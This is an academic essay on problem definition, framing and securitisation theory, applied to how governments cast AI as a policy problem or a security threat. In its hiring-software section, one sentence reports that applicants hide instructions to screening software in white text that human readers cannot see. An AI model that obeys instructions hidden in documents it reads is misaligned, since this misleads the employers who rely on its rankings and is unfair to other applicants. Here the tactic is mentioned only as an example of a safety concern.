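# How AI risks are defined as policy problems and security threats

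## How a condition becomes a public problem

Problem definition is the part of policy-making in which people settle what is wrong, who or what causes it and who should fix it. Every law, treaty and budget rests on such an account, even when nobody writes it down. Political scientists, sociologists and scholars of International Relations (the academic study of politics between states) have developed ways to study this process that suit artificial intelligence as well as they suit crime or the climate. Officials have described AI as a cause of discrimination, a source of economic growth, a weapon and a danger to human survival, and each description comes with different laws and different people in charge. The most drastic form of problem definition is securitisation, in which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics.

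### Conditions and problems

Many bad things never reach a government's agenda. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), still a common starting point, the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished problems from conditions, which people put up with. Conditions become problems when people believe that "we should do something about them" (Kingdon, quoted in Knaggård, *Framing the Problem*, 2013).

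Officials notice conditions through indicators (routinely measured numbers, such as carbon dioxide emissions), focusing events such as floods, and feedback on existing programmes. They still have to decide that the government should act. A training table from Cochrane, a network that reviews health evidence, lists three ways people reach that judgement: comparing the present with an ideal, comparing their country with others, and putting the subject in a particular category. Kingdon's example of a category was transport for disabled Americans. A city that treats this as a transport problem can send vans to people's doors, but if it is a civil rights problem, the city has to fit lifts to its buses and underground stations so that everyone can use the same service, which costs much more.

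Knaggård argues that somebody has to interpret a temperature curve before anyone can act on it, whereas problems in Kingdon's account seem to appear by themselves. Knaggård calls the people who do this "knowledge brokers". They put research or experience into terms that politicians can use, and Knaggård follows them through Swedish and international climate politics from 1975 to 2007. The meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had close ties to Sweden's Social Democratic government, and later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change persuaded officials that human emissions were the cause and that the answer was to reduce them. They left open how to do so. In Knaggård's reading, persistence and access to policy-makers were crucial to their success, and the quality of the knowledge did not necessarily matter most. Climate politics depends heavily on science, which gives scientists an initial advantage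 they may not have elsewhere.

Once people agree that something is a problem, they argue about its cause. Deborah Stone, another American political scientist, called the competing explanations causal stories and sorted them by two questions: did someone act on purpose, and did someone want the result? Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, gives examples of Stone's four types:

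- Accidental: nobody steered events and nobody wanted the harm, as with a hurricane.
- Intentional: someone knowingly did harm, as when cigarette makers went on selling after they had evidence of the danger.
- Inadvertent: someone acted on purpose and got a result they did not want. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 aimed to close gaps in American schooling and led schools to neglect art, history and music.
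- Mechanical: a machine, or a person who follows orders like one, carries out what somebody else designed.

The chapter's example of the mechanical type is Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018, though it doesn't fit the category neatly. Human error caused the alert, while officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it. The remedy could be to discipline an employee or to buy new software, depending on which of the two a listener focuses on. Stone thought such disputes were about more than the order of events. In a passage quoted by Warnement (2015) in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, Stone calls them fights over whether anyone can control the harm and who has to answer for it. People who might be blamed have reason to call the harm an accident, while people who want new rules have reason to find someone who could have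 prevented it.

### Frames and what they leave out

A frame is a way of describing an issue that conveys a whole account of this sort. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gave the definition that much later work uses. To frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember, in a way that promotes a certain view of it. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. In Entman's example, the Cold War frame in American news about foreign countries, the problem was a civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that they were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and many frames lack one or two of them.

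Entman put as much weight on omission as on selection. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians and journalists argued fiercely about whether to attack Iraq at once or give sanctions more time, with war likely later. Hardly anyone proposed that Iraq and Kuwait negotiate, so news reports rarely covered the option. Voters who had not heard of it put no pressure on politicians to consider it. A framing contest is a struggle to have one's own frame accepted as the basis for a decision, and the Iraq case shows that people can argue intensely in such a contest while considering only a few of the options.

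Finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Entman warned that readers' settled ideas can make them miss a point the writer stressed or focus on one the writer played down. Experiments are needed to test whether frames change opinion or policy.

Policies, as well as speeches and news reports, show how a problem has been defined. Carol Bacchi, an Australian political scientist, works backwards from the policy. Her premise in *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach* (2012) is that what someone proposes to do about a thing reveals what they think needs to change. If a government offers women training to improve their chances of promotion, it has assumed that their lack of training holds them back, and has left out the behaviour of the people who decide on promotions. Similarly, whoever drafts a law obliging AI companies to publish their safety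 tests assumes that outsiders lack information and that somebody will act on it once they have it.

Bacchi turns this into six questions. What is the problem represented to be? What assumptions underlie this representation? How did it come about? What does it leave unproblematic, and could people think about the problem differently? How does it affect people's lives? Where do people produce and defend it, and how could others challenge it? The analyst must then ask the same questions about their own proposals.

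Bacchi looks for premises that policy-makers never examined, not for manipulation, so the method differs from the study of framing as a tactic. *A critical explanation of uses of Carol Bacchi's WPR approach* connects this interest in knowledge and power to the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Early readers thought the method was meant to uncover the "real" problem, and Bacchi lengthened its name to prevent that misreading. Bacchi also rejects the view that any truth is as good as any other, and points to the troubling conditions in which people live. Still, the six questions are better at exposing an assumption than at testing it. A lack of training may in fact hold some women back, and only evidence about promotions can settle whether it does.

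### Why "constructed" does not mean "unreal"

Social constructivism, a similar idea in International Relations, holds that shared ideas give material facts their political meaning. *Constructing International Politics* (Wendt, 1995) gives the best-known example. Five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones do, because Americans regard the British as friends and the North Koreans as enemies.

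Wendt was answering John Mearsheimer, a leading neorealist. Neorealists explain what states do by how material power is distributed among them, in a world with no government above states. Wendt accepted much of this, including that states want to survive and can never be certain of each other's intentions. But he argued that the structure they act in also includes shared knowledge and practices, meaning what states repeatedly do to one another. When states distrust each other so much that they assume the worst, they are in a security dilemma, in which each arms because the others do. When they trust each other to settle disputes without war, they form a security community, even though they still have tanks and missiles. In his view, the Cold War ended once the great powers stopped acting on the shared understanding that had sustained it.

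The threat can still be real. A banknote has value only because people treat it as money, but a tenant who stops believing in money still owes rent. Wendt wrote that the Cold War was likewise an external fact for each person, as real for constructivists as for Mearsheimer. The physical world also sets limits, and people who misjudge them may suffer for it. Wendt's example was Montezuma, who supposedly took the Spanish for gods. Historians, including Camilla Townsend, have since rejected that story, but the point does not depend on it. An AI model that can find flaws in encryption can do so whatever anyone calls it. But whether a government sees the model as a research tool or a weapon depends partly on who holds it and what the government and the holder have come to expect of each other.

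The main realist reply is Copeland's objection, in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, that Wendt's later book-length version of the theory neglected how uncertainty affects the behaviour of states. A government that trusts its neighbour today cannot know who will govern there in ten years, and may arm for that reason alone. Wendt had partly answered this in his earlier article by distinguishing what is possible from what is probable. People walk to work, for example, although they cannot be sure of arriving safely. This answer is persuasive for Britain and the United States, which have been allies for decades, but weaker for two rivals that develop a new technology in secret and have no such record to rely on.

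### Professions, institutions and shared futures

Finnemore and Wendt recall in *When “Old” Constructivism Was New* that the phrase "social construction" came to International Relations from sociology. In surveys of International Relations scholars, the share who described their own approach as constructivist rose from 15% in 2004 to 25% in 2017. Sociologists focus less on states than on the people and organisations that define problems.

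The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the term "field" for an arena, such as law, medicine or computer science, where people compete for standing under rules that most of them accept. Degrees, posts and reputation give some members more authority than others to say what counts as a serious question. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott described how whole professions compete to claim problems by showing that they can diagnose, reason about and treat them. Clergy once dealt with ordinary unhappiness, but neurologists and then psychiatrists took it over and made it a medical matter. No profession has established such a claim to AI risk. Computer scientists, lawyers, economists and security officials can each diagnose part of it and offer a treatment from their own profession.

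Organisations also differ in what they regard as a good reason. Sociologists call the assumptions behind these judgements institutional logics. Patricia Thornton and William Ocasio (1999) studied American college textbook publishers between 1958 and 1990, as a market logic of growth and acquisitions replaced an editorial logic in which prestige came from authors and lists. The change affected which circumstances led a firm to replace its chief executive. A problem that an editor would have thought urgent could seem trivial to a manager who watched market share. A university laboratory and a listed company can likewise disagree about which problems are urgent when they consider whether to release the same AI model.

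In *Containing the Atom* (2009), Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of a desirable society that a nation expects to reach through science and technology, and that its institutions build into their plans. They compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the body that would keep a dangerous technology under control, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. Protest and regulation then took different courses in the two countries. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of these visions, because South Korea also had to import most of its energy, which would have made reactors attractive under any vision.

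Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, use research on technological hype to explain how visions can shape a technology before it works. People who share high expectations set agendas, attract money and recruit allies, and over time they turn their promises into requirements and specifications. The forecasts seldom come true as stated, but they still influence what engineers build.

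### A hiring algorithm in three frames

Suppose that a large employer buys software which reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Three groups could describe it as follows.

| | Discrimination | Productivity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The software turns down qualified people because of sex, race, age or disability | Employers hire slowly, at high cost and often badly | The software fails in ways its developer did not foresee, and nobody notices |
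| Remedy | Bias audits, lawsuits, a right to an explanation | Research funding, training, fewer obstacles to adoption | Tests before release, activity logs, human oversight, incident reports |
| Venue (the body with authority) | Courts and civil rights agencies | Economics and commerce ministries | Product safety regulators and standards bodies |
| Experts | Employment lawyers, statisticians, rejected applicants | Economists, occupational psychologists, managers | Software engineers, security testers |

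Facts support each column. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after engineers found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. On productivity, *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, covers 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored job test. Employees hired using the test stayed about 15% longer, and managers who often overruled it got worse results. On safety, applicants have hidden instructions to hiring software in white text on a white page, which a human reader cannot see.

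All of these things can be true of the same product, but the frames lead to different views on what to do next. An audit that reassures a civil rights lawyer looks like delay to an economist, and a security tester learns nothing from it about hidden text. A rule can also be narrow within its own frame. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers to commission an independent bias audit before they use such tools. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. If we read the law backwards, as Bacchi does, it treats bias as a difference in selection rates between those groups and leaves out age and disability.

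Causal stories matter here because the law treats intended and unintended harm differently. Amazon's engineers did not intend their hiring software to reject women, so theirs is an inadvertent story. American employment law has long allowed claims over practices that disproportionately harm one group without good business reason, even if nobody intended the harm. But inadvertent stories have carried less weight at federal agencies since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. His order left these cases largely to private plaintiffs and the states.

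Changing how an issue is described can change who has a stake in it, whose expertise is relevant and even who has formal authority to decide. Schiff (2024) makes this argument about American AI policy in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*. Of 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter from 2017 to 2019, Schiff found that 417 used an innovation frame, 413 an ethics frame and 187 a frame of competition with other countries, chiefly China. Although the innovation and ethics frames were about equally common, they may not have been equally influential. Schiff notes that people who work on innovation and national security tend to have higher status and better access to government than civil society groups do. They would keep that advantage even if everyone used the same words.

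Some actors raise a concern that fits none of the three columns, which is who controls the technology. Ulnicane and colleagues studied 49 AI policy documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, think tanks and others in Europe and the United States. They found a frame in which the problem is the dominance of a few large companies and the solution is a more active state and more public participation. The documents were vague about how to stop those companies from capturing the new arrangements too. Applied to hiring, this frame would shift attention from the individual employer to the few firms that supply the software.

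### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists who call for restraint in AI often point to a meeting of biologists half a century ago. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, took AI researchers to the same conference centre to draft principles for their field. The earlier meeting concerned recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg dropped the plan. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they knew more.

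About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how paused experiments with recombinant DNA could resume. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them at the opening that they would not discuss using the technique to alter human genes or to wage biological warfare. That left the danger that a modified organism might escape from a laboratory by accident.

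In Entman's terms, the frame was nearly complete. The problem was escape, the cause was an error by well-meaning researchers, the judgement was that responsible scientists take precautions, and the remedy was containment. Participants agreed to match the strictness of precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. Physical barriers ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Biological barriers, the newer idea, consisted of using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Participants also agreed to postpone a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American biomedical research, turned the scheme into detailed guidelines for the scientists it funded. Compliance was voluntary for private companies.

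A causal story about intent would have required different safeguards and different experts. Weakened bacteria do not stop a government that wants a weapon, and the relevant experts would have been diplomats and intelligence officers. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and came into force a month after the meeting, offered a venue for that problem, but it had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union, which had sent scientists to Asilomar, was then building up a secret weapons programme that would draw on the new genetics. A discussion among biologists would be very unlikely to have uncovered the programme, but it might have produced support for inspections.

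Berg defended the choice in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004). He wrote that laboratory safety needed an answer at once, while the applications critics had in mind were still far off, and that the organisers had assumed society would deal with the other questions as they came close enough to assess. Later events partly support this defence. People could answer the narrow question in a few days. Research restarted, the feared accidents did not follow, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax the rules within a few years.

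Sheldon Krimsky was more critical in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), his history of the controversy. He argued that by treating the issue as a technical hazard, the organisers had also decided who was competent to judge it. Microbiologists can estimate whether a bacterium will survive in a drain, but they have no special authority on whether anyone should redesign human beings. Senator Edward Kennedy had complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause.

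Self-interest accounts for part of this. The participants wanted to get back to work, and lawyers had warned them at the meeting that they could be liable for injuries. Many preferred to write their own rules before Congress imposed some. Yet in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents, including Krimsky, to examine the danger. After months of hearings, the board reached much the same view on safety as the Asilomar participants and recommended that the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. Excluding outsiders from Asilomar seems to have affected the answer about containment less than the choice of which questions to leave off the agenda.

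Benjamin Hurlbut took up that point forty years later in *Remembering the Future* (2015), a chapter in a book on sociotechnical imaginaries that Jasanoff and Kim edited. Hurlbut argues that Asilomar's lasting product is a belief about science and society, in which scientists create the new, the law lags behind, and scientists must therefore tell everyone else when a possibility is real enough to deserve debate. Berg's defence relies on this belief, since somebody has to decide when a question has come close enough. In January 2015 Berg and Baltimore met with a small group in Napa, California, to discuss a new gene-editing tool. The group concluded that the time had come for a public debate about altering human heredity, one of the two subjects that Baltimore had kept off the agenda in 1975.

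## How an issue is turned into a security threat

Baltimore also kept biological warfare off the agenda at Asilomar. Governments already treated it as a security matter, with military budgets, secret research and a small circle of officials cleared to discuss it. Securitisation theory is an account of how an issue comes to be treated this way.

The theory's founders worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen as the Cold War was ending, and colleagues later called them the Copenhagen School. Scholars were then arguing about what the word "security" should cover. Traditionalists wanted to limit it to the use of military force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. Barry Buzan, a British scholar, sorted the newer dangers into sectors. Ole Wæver, a Danish colleague, liked the scheme but feared that the list would grow to cover all of politics. His *Securitization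 and Desecuritization* (1995) challenged the debate's assumptions that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better.

The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that saying some sentences is itself an action. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. Wæver thought that the word "security" works in the same way. A state official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to do whatever is necessary to stop it.

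### The parts of a securitising move

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, turned this idea into a full theory. They placed public issues on a scale from non-politicised to politicised to securitised. The state leaves a non-politicised issue alone, and nobody debates it in public. A politicised issue is part of public policy, so the government has to make decisions and spend money on it, and opponents can object. People treat a securitised issue as a matter of survival, to be handled outside the normal rules. The same issue can be at different points on the scale in different countries. For example, religion is a matter of state in Iran, but much less so in France.

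The number of deaths an issue causes does not determine whether governments treat it as a security threat. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) compares traffic accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill many more people each year, but governments deal with them through speed limits and road design. Since September 2001, governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and wars.

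To illustrate the parts of the theory, suppose a defence minister tells parliament, "If a hostile state builds superintelligent AI before we do, this country will not survive as a free nation, so the army must take over every large AI laboratory by the end of the year."

| Part | Meaning | In the minister's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Securitising actor | Whoever declares the threat | The defence minister |
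| Referent object | The thing said to be threatened and to have a claim to survive | The country, as a free nation |
| Source of the threat | Whatever endangers the referent object | A hostile state that has superintelligent AI |
| Existential claim | The statement that survival is at stake | "Will not survive" |
| Extraordinary measures | Steps that ordinary rules would not allow | Military control of private laboratories |
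| Audience | Those whose acceptance the actor needs | Parliament, and perhaps voters and laboratory staff |

The threat in this sentence is that somebody else gets AI first, not AI itself, so the army would presumably make the laboratories work faster. A minister who feared that AI would escape human control might also send in the army, but to slow the work down.

A minister who calls AI a security threat has only made a securitising move. The issue becomes securitised if the audience accepts the claim. Buzan and colleagues did not require the government to use emergency measures, only that the argument win enough support for the government to justify steps it could not have justified before. On this definition, parliament could securitise AI by agreeing with the minister, even if the government never sent the army into a laboratory.

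An attempt to present an issue as a security threat is more likely to succeed under three conditions. The claim has to follow the usual pattern of security talk, with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a possible way out. The speaker needs a position of authority, such as that of a defence minister. It also helps if the alleged threat resembles things that people already fear. Tanks on a border are easy to present as a threat because tanks have crossed borders before. Nobody has seen a superintelligent AI, but a hostile state named in a minister's warning about AI may have a long record of attacks.

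The Covid-19 pandemic shows the whole sequence. In March 2020 President Macron told the French that they were "at war", and other leaders used similar language, though Sweden's largely avoided it. Curfews and lockdowns followed, and critics demanded more parliamentary scrutiny and more proportionate rules. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, identify the leaders as securitising actors, their citizens as the audience, the virus as the threat, and the nation, the welfare state and individual people as the referent objects.

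### Moving an issue back into politics

Wæver was at least as interested in desecuritisation, which means moving an issue from the language and procedures of security back to ordinary politics. He summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" His model was Europe in the last decades of the Cold War. Communist governments in Eastern Europe regarded almost any contact with the West as a danger to their survival, which gave them a reason to suppress it. West German leaders such as Willy Brandt therefore tried to reassure them. A government that felt safe within its borders would find it harder to present a family visit or a human rights complaint as a security matter.

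In 1989 the same governments lost the ability to securitise. They had lacked legitimacy for years and their economies were doing badly, but in Wæver's view the new factor was that the elites no longer believed in themselves. In earlier crises a new leader had called for order and officials had complied, but this time nobody wanted to take on that role. Wæver had written about failures of this kind early that year, but admitted that the collapse still surprised him. Part of the collapse has a simpler, military explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the regimes, so leaders could no longer rely on Soviet force to back a call for order.

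*Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2011) distinguishes four ways, besides reassurance, that an issue can stop being treated as a security threat. Rivals can stabilise a conflict, as in Brandt's policy. A new threat can replace an old one. People can settle the grievance that made an issue look dangerous. An issue can also disappear because those who suffer from it have no voice, which does not help them.

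Wæver doubted that the environment should be treated as a security issue. Ideas about security grew out of war, in which one side tries to impose its will on another, whereas most people who damage the environment do not intend to. Calling the damage a security problem also suggests that the state should defend everyone against it, although much of the remedy is for people to change how they farm, travel and heat their homes.

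### Persuasion, routines and databases

Wæver's comparison with promises does not fully fit securitisation. A registrar who says the right words marries a couple whether or not the guests are moved, but a government minister who warns of hostile AI has to convince people. Austin distinguished illocutionary acts, which a speaker performs in saying something, such as promising or warning, from perlocutionary acts, which the speaker performs by having an effect on others, such as frightening or persuading them. The Copenhagen School defined securitisation as an illocutionary act but made its success depend on a perlocutionary one.

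Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, puts persuasion at the centre of securitisation. He calls the Copenhagen version of the theory philosophical and his own sociological. In his version, securitisation is a strategy that people pursue in particular circumstances, using metaphors, emotions, stereotypes, silence and even lies. Speakers and listeners bring habits and unequal power to the exchange. They also influence each other, so a researcher has to find out who the audience was rather than assume it. Balzacq adds a sense that time is running out, which the minister's deadline creates. The minister's sentence would be more likely to persuade people in the week after a cyberattack on hospitals than in a quiet August, and more likely to persuade a defence committee than a conference of software engineers.

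The older version still has defenders. In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, Vuori (2025) argues that a securitising move can change people's rights and duties, as a declaration of war does, and that this is separate from whether it frightens anyone. He accepts that context affects the result, but argues that if researchers explain everything by context, nobody is responsible for choosing to speak. The two versions also require different evidence. The text of the minister's speech is enough to establish what powers the minister claimed, but only votes, polls or private papers can show whether the speech changed anyone's mind.

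Didier Bigo and other scholars, often called the Paris School, found that securitisation can happen without speeches. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) explains the school's work through Bourdieu's concept of a field. Police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts meet, share methods and compete over who understands danger best. As they took on terrorism, drug trafficking, migration and asylum, they came to treat all four as parts of one continuous problem. Questions of inequality or injustice, which other professions might have raised, received less attention.

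Databases can have the same effect. The European Union created Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to work out which country should handle a claim. Since 2015, police have also been able to search it when investigating serious crimes. An asylum seeker can thus become a possible suspect even if no minister has said that asylum seekers are dangerous. Balzacq found that as officials linked such systems, some staff who had not worked in security began to see themselves as security professionals. Tugba Basaran studied the waiting zones where airports hold foreign travellers and noted that governments often create them under ordinary laws.

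If Bigo and Basaran are right, extraordinary measures cannot be the only sign that securitisation has taken place. In AI policy, it might also happen through routine steps, such as an export office asking who is buying advanced chips, keeping a list of the buyers and later sharing it with an intelligence agency. But almost any official practice could then count as securitisation, and Baele and Thomson report complaints that the term has become a catch-all.

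### Threats to humanity, and risks without an enemy

Buzan and Wæver introduced the term "macrosecuritisation" in 2009 for securitisation on behalf of something larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. The minister would have attempted this by saying that humanity, and not just the country, would not survive. Governments can also connect smaller security claims to a larger one. During the Cold War, governments on every continent presented local quarrels as part of the struggle between communism and the free world.

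Buzan and Wæver thought that states and civilisations last better than humanity as referent objects (the things said to be under threat), perhaps because they have a clear rival to define themselves against. The political scientist Nathan Sears later blamed great-power rivalry for most failures of macrosecuritisation, in which an issue is presented as a threat to something larger than a state, such as humanity. Buzan and Wæver also acknowledged that it is hard to identify the audience that must accept such a claim. No parliament can accept it on behalf of humanity, so in practice the most powerful states have to agree.

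Olaf Corry's concept of riskification (2012), from his work on climate politics, distinguishes threats from risks by the kind of danger, whatever its scale. A threat is a direct cause of harm, and people try to defeat it. A risk is a condition that could lead to harm, and people try to manage it over the long term through precaution, safety margins and regulation. A riskified version of the minister's sentence might be: "Advanced AI could help criminals attack the power grid, so developers must test their models and grid operators must keep spare capacity." This version has no enemy state, deadline or call to suspend the normal rules. It still differs from ordinary politics, in which the government would weigh the cost of the tests against everything else it could do with the money.

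### Objections and replies

The minister needs the audience's acceptance, but the audience could be the cabinet, parliament, voters, foreign allies or the engineers who would have to take orders from the army. Buzan and colleagues said little about this, and Wæver later agreed that the term needed a better definition. Mark Salter proposed that there are several audiences, including the public, elites, technical staff and scientists, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe distinguished moral support from formal support, using the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as an example. In his account, Tony Blair failed to win over the public but obtained Parliament's agreement, which was enough for the invasion to go ahead.

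Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka therefore advise researchers to look for the "enabling audience", meaning whoever gives the actor the power to act. This works well where there is a recorded vote, but less well where a few officials decide in secret, because a historian may have to wait decades to learn whom they had to convince. Researchers who study only speeches will also miss people who cannot risk making a securitising move. Lene Hansen's example was women threatened with honour killings, who may put themselves in greater danger by asking for protection.

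Success is equally hard to observe. An argument is supposed to gain enough "resonance" to justify emergency steps, but Buzan and colleagues did not say how much is enough. Nicole Jackson looked for a change in policy in her study of trafficking in Central Asia, but policies change by degrees and for many reasons. Georgios Karyotis and colleagues (2025) use a scale that runs from overwhelming failure to overwhelming success. Vuori distinguishes between making a proper securitising move, changing the status of the issue, and achieving what the speaker wanted. The minister, for example, could make the case properly and win the vote but still fail to achieve the goal if the best researchers then left the country.

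These refinements make a case easier to describe but do not provide a threshold, so it is safer to record audience acceptance and government action separately. Researchers have also tended to choose cases where securitisation succeeded, which makes security language look more powerful than it is. Baele and Thomson add that many studies do not explain how the speeches were chosen.

Another objection is that the theory generalises from European democracies. It relies on a contrast between emergency measures and normal politics, in which parliaments debate and courts can overrule ministers. Claire Wilkinson, who worked on Kyrgyzstan, complained of a "Westphalian straitjacket", a reference to the 1648 treaties that textbooks treat as the origin of the European state system. Vuori replied that rulers who face no competitive elections still have to justify themselves to somebody, if only to party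 officials and the security services, and has analysed China's campaign against the Falun Gong religious movement in these terms. On this view, a researcher has to establish for each country who the audience is and which measures are extraordinary. American scholars have made little use of the theory. Baele and Thomson counted more than seventy articles about securitisation since 1995 in *Security Dialogue*, a European journal, three in the American journal *Security Studies* and none in *International Security*.

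The most bitter dispute has been over race. In *Is securitization theory racist?*, Howell and Richter-Montpetit (2019) argue that racist thought is part of the theory's foundations. They say the Copenhagen authors imagine normal politics as reasoned, civilised dialogue and securitisation as a possible return to something uncivilised, and that this contrast has a long racial history. According to Duck of Minerva's *It isn't just about Wæver and Buzan* (2020), a blog post on the dispute, Howell and Richter-Montpetit concluded that scholars should abandon the theory and even the word "securitization".

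Wæver and Buzan rejected the charge. *Racism and Security Studies*, a page by the Copenhagen research centre CRIC that introduces their reply, calls the analysis behind the charge "exceptionally flawed", and the reply's title compares the critics' method to a deepfake. The Duck of Minerva post also calls the critics' reading tendentious. Montesinos Coleman (2023), in *Racism! What do you mean?*, argues instead that the critics underestimated the problem, because colonialism and racism affect unstated assumptions throughout security studies.

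Whether the founders' texts deserve the charge does not settle whether their categories fit a particular case. But the critics' point about normal politics affects how researchers should use the theory. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to an image from a shop's camera. The police acted under normal rules, with no declared emergency, so researchers who look for harm only where governments suspend those rules will miss cases like this.

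### Whether to securitise AI

Buzan and colleagues regarded desecuritisation as the best option in the long run. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about AI. They coded 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and news organisations for the language of threat and of risk. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, 10.7% of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.6% and 20.3%.

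These counts show that two parts of the American government described AI differently, though a commission on national security was always likely to write about the armed forces. They do not show which description produces better policy, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue from incentives. They argue that a government that sees AI as a contest with an enemy will spend more on winning, take fewer precautions and find agreements harder to reach. In the extreme case, it might bomb a rival's data centres before the rival could finish a decisive system. Emergency powers also let officials avoid scrutiny. Risk management does not require an enemy, so rivals can work on it together, and it can continue for decades.

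Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that many proposals for AI need no securitisation. For example, Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and test results, and makers of medicines and aircraft are used to similar duties. But the order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, so the example is less ordinary than it looks. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that risk management has drawbacks too, because it can make people feel permanently insecure and encourage them to monitor themselves.

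There is also a reasonable case for treating an issue as a security threat, because security language brings attention, money and organisations that can act quickly. When Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, President Obama called it a national security priority and set up a military command centre in Liberia, arguing that the armed forces were better at logistics than anyone else. Stefan Elbe found that treating HIV/AIDS as a security threat similarly raised its priority and released resources. He also found serious drawbacks, since it encouraged governments to put their own countries first and gave more of the work to soldiers and intelligence officers, who could override patients' rights.

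Measures that a state takes for selfish reasons may also protect others. If the United States makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for criminals to steal. A state that fears biological attack may require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which makes other countries safer too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up biological weapons for reasons of their own before they negotiated a treaty. They also think that AI would probably have to be securitised before a government could register and control every model above a certain capability.

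Rita Floyd, another scholar of security, argues that securitisation can be morally right if the threat is real, the thing under threat deserves protection and the response is appropriate. The minister's sentence is weakest on the last condition. Even if the hostile state is close to superintelligence, the army might run a laboratory badly, and a hurried programme might be unsafe. A warning that criminals or foreign spies could steal powerful models would support a more limited response, such as better locks and background checks. The threat a government names and the action it takes may matter more than whether it uses the word "security".

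### Comparing cases and testing explanations

E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, suggests asking "Security for whom? Security from what? And security by whom?" To compare AI with nuclear weapons, or Washington with Beijing, takes a somewhat longer list:

1. Who defined the problem, and what gave them the authority to do so?
2. What did they say was threatened, and by what?
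3. Who had to agree, and did they?
4. Which measures became possible?
5. Which risks dropped out of the discussion?
6. Do interests, capabilities or events explain the result better than framing does?

Rival explanations are difficult to rule out because alarming language and new policies often have a common cause. Securitisation theory was not built to test them. Wæver resisted attempts to make it a causal model, and Vuori holds that securitisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a security policy. The tests have to come from ordinary historical method. If parliament voted to put the laboratories in the minister's case under military control, different evidence would support different explanations of the vote.

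| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Framing | Members who had opposed military control changed their minds after they accepted the minister's description, although nothing else of importance had changed. They gave the same reason in private. |
| Interests | The defence ministry had drafted the same bill two years earlier and justified it as a way to save money. |
| Capabilities | The hostile state had demonstrated a far stronger AI system, and governments that described AI in quite different terms took similar steps. |
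| Events | Parliament acted just after an AI system had caused a blackout, and earlier warnings in the same words had failed. |

Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but a speech that comes before a law may only announce a decision that ministers have already made. Private papers are better evidence than speeches, because people speaking in public choose reasons their listeners will accept. Failed attempts to present an issue as a threat are also useful. If a general and a scientist make the same claim in the same month and only the general gets a hearing, the speaker's authority probably mattered more than the words.

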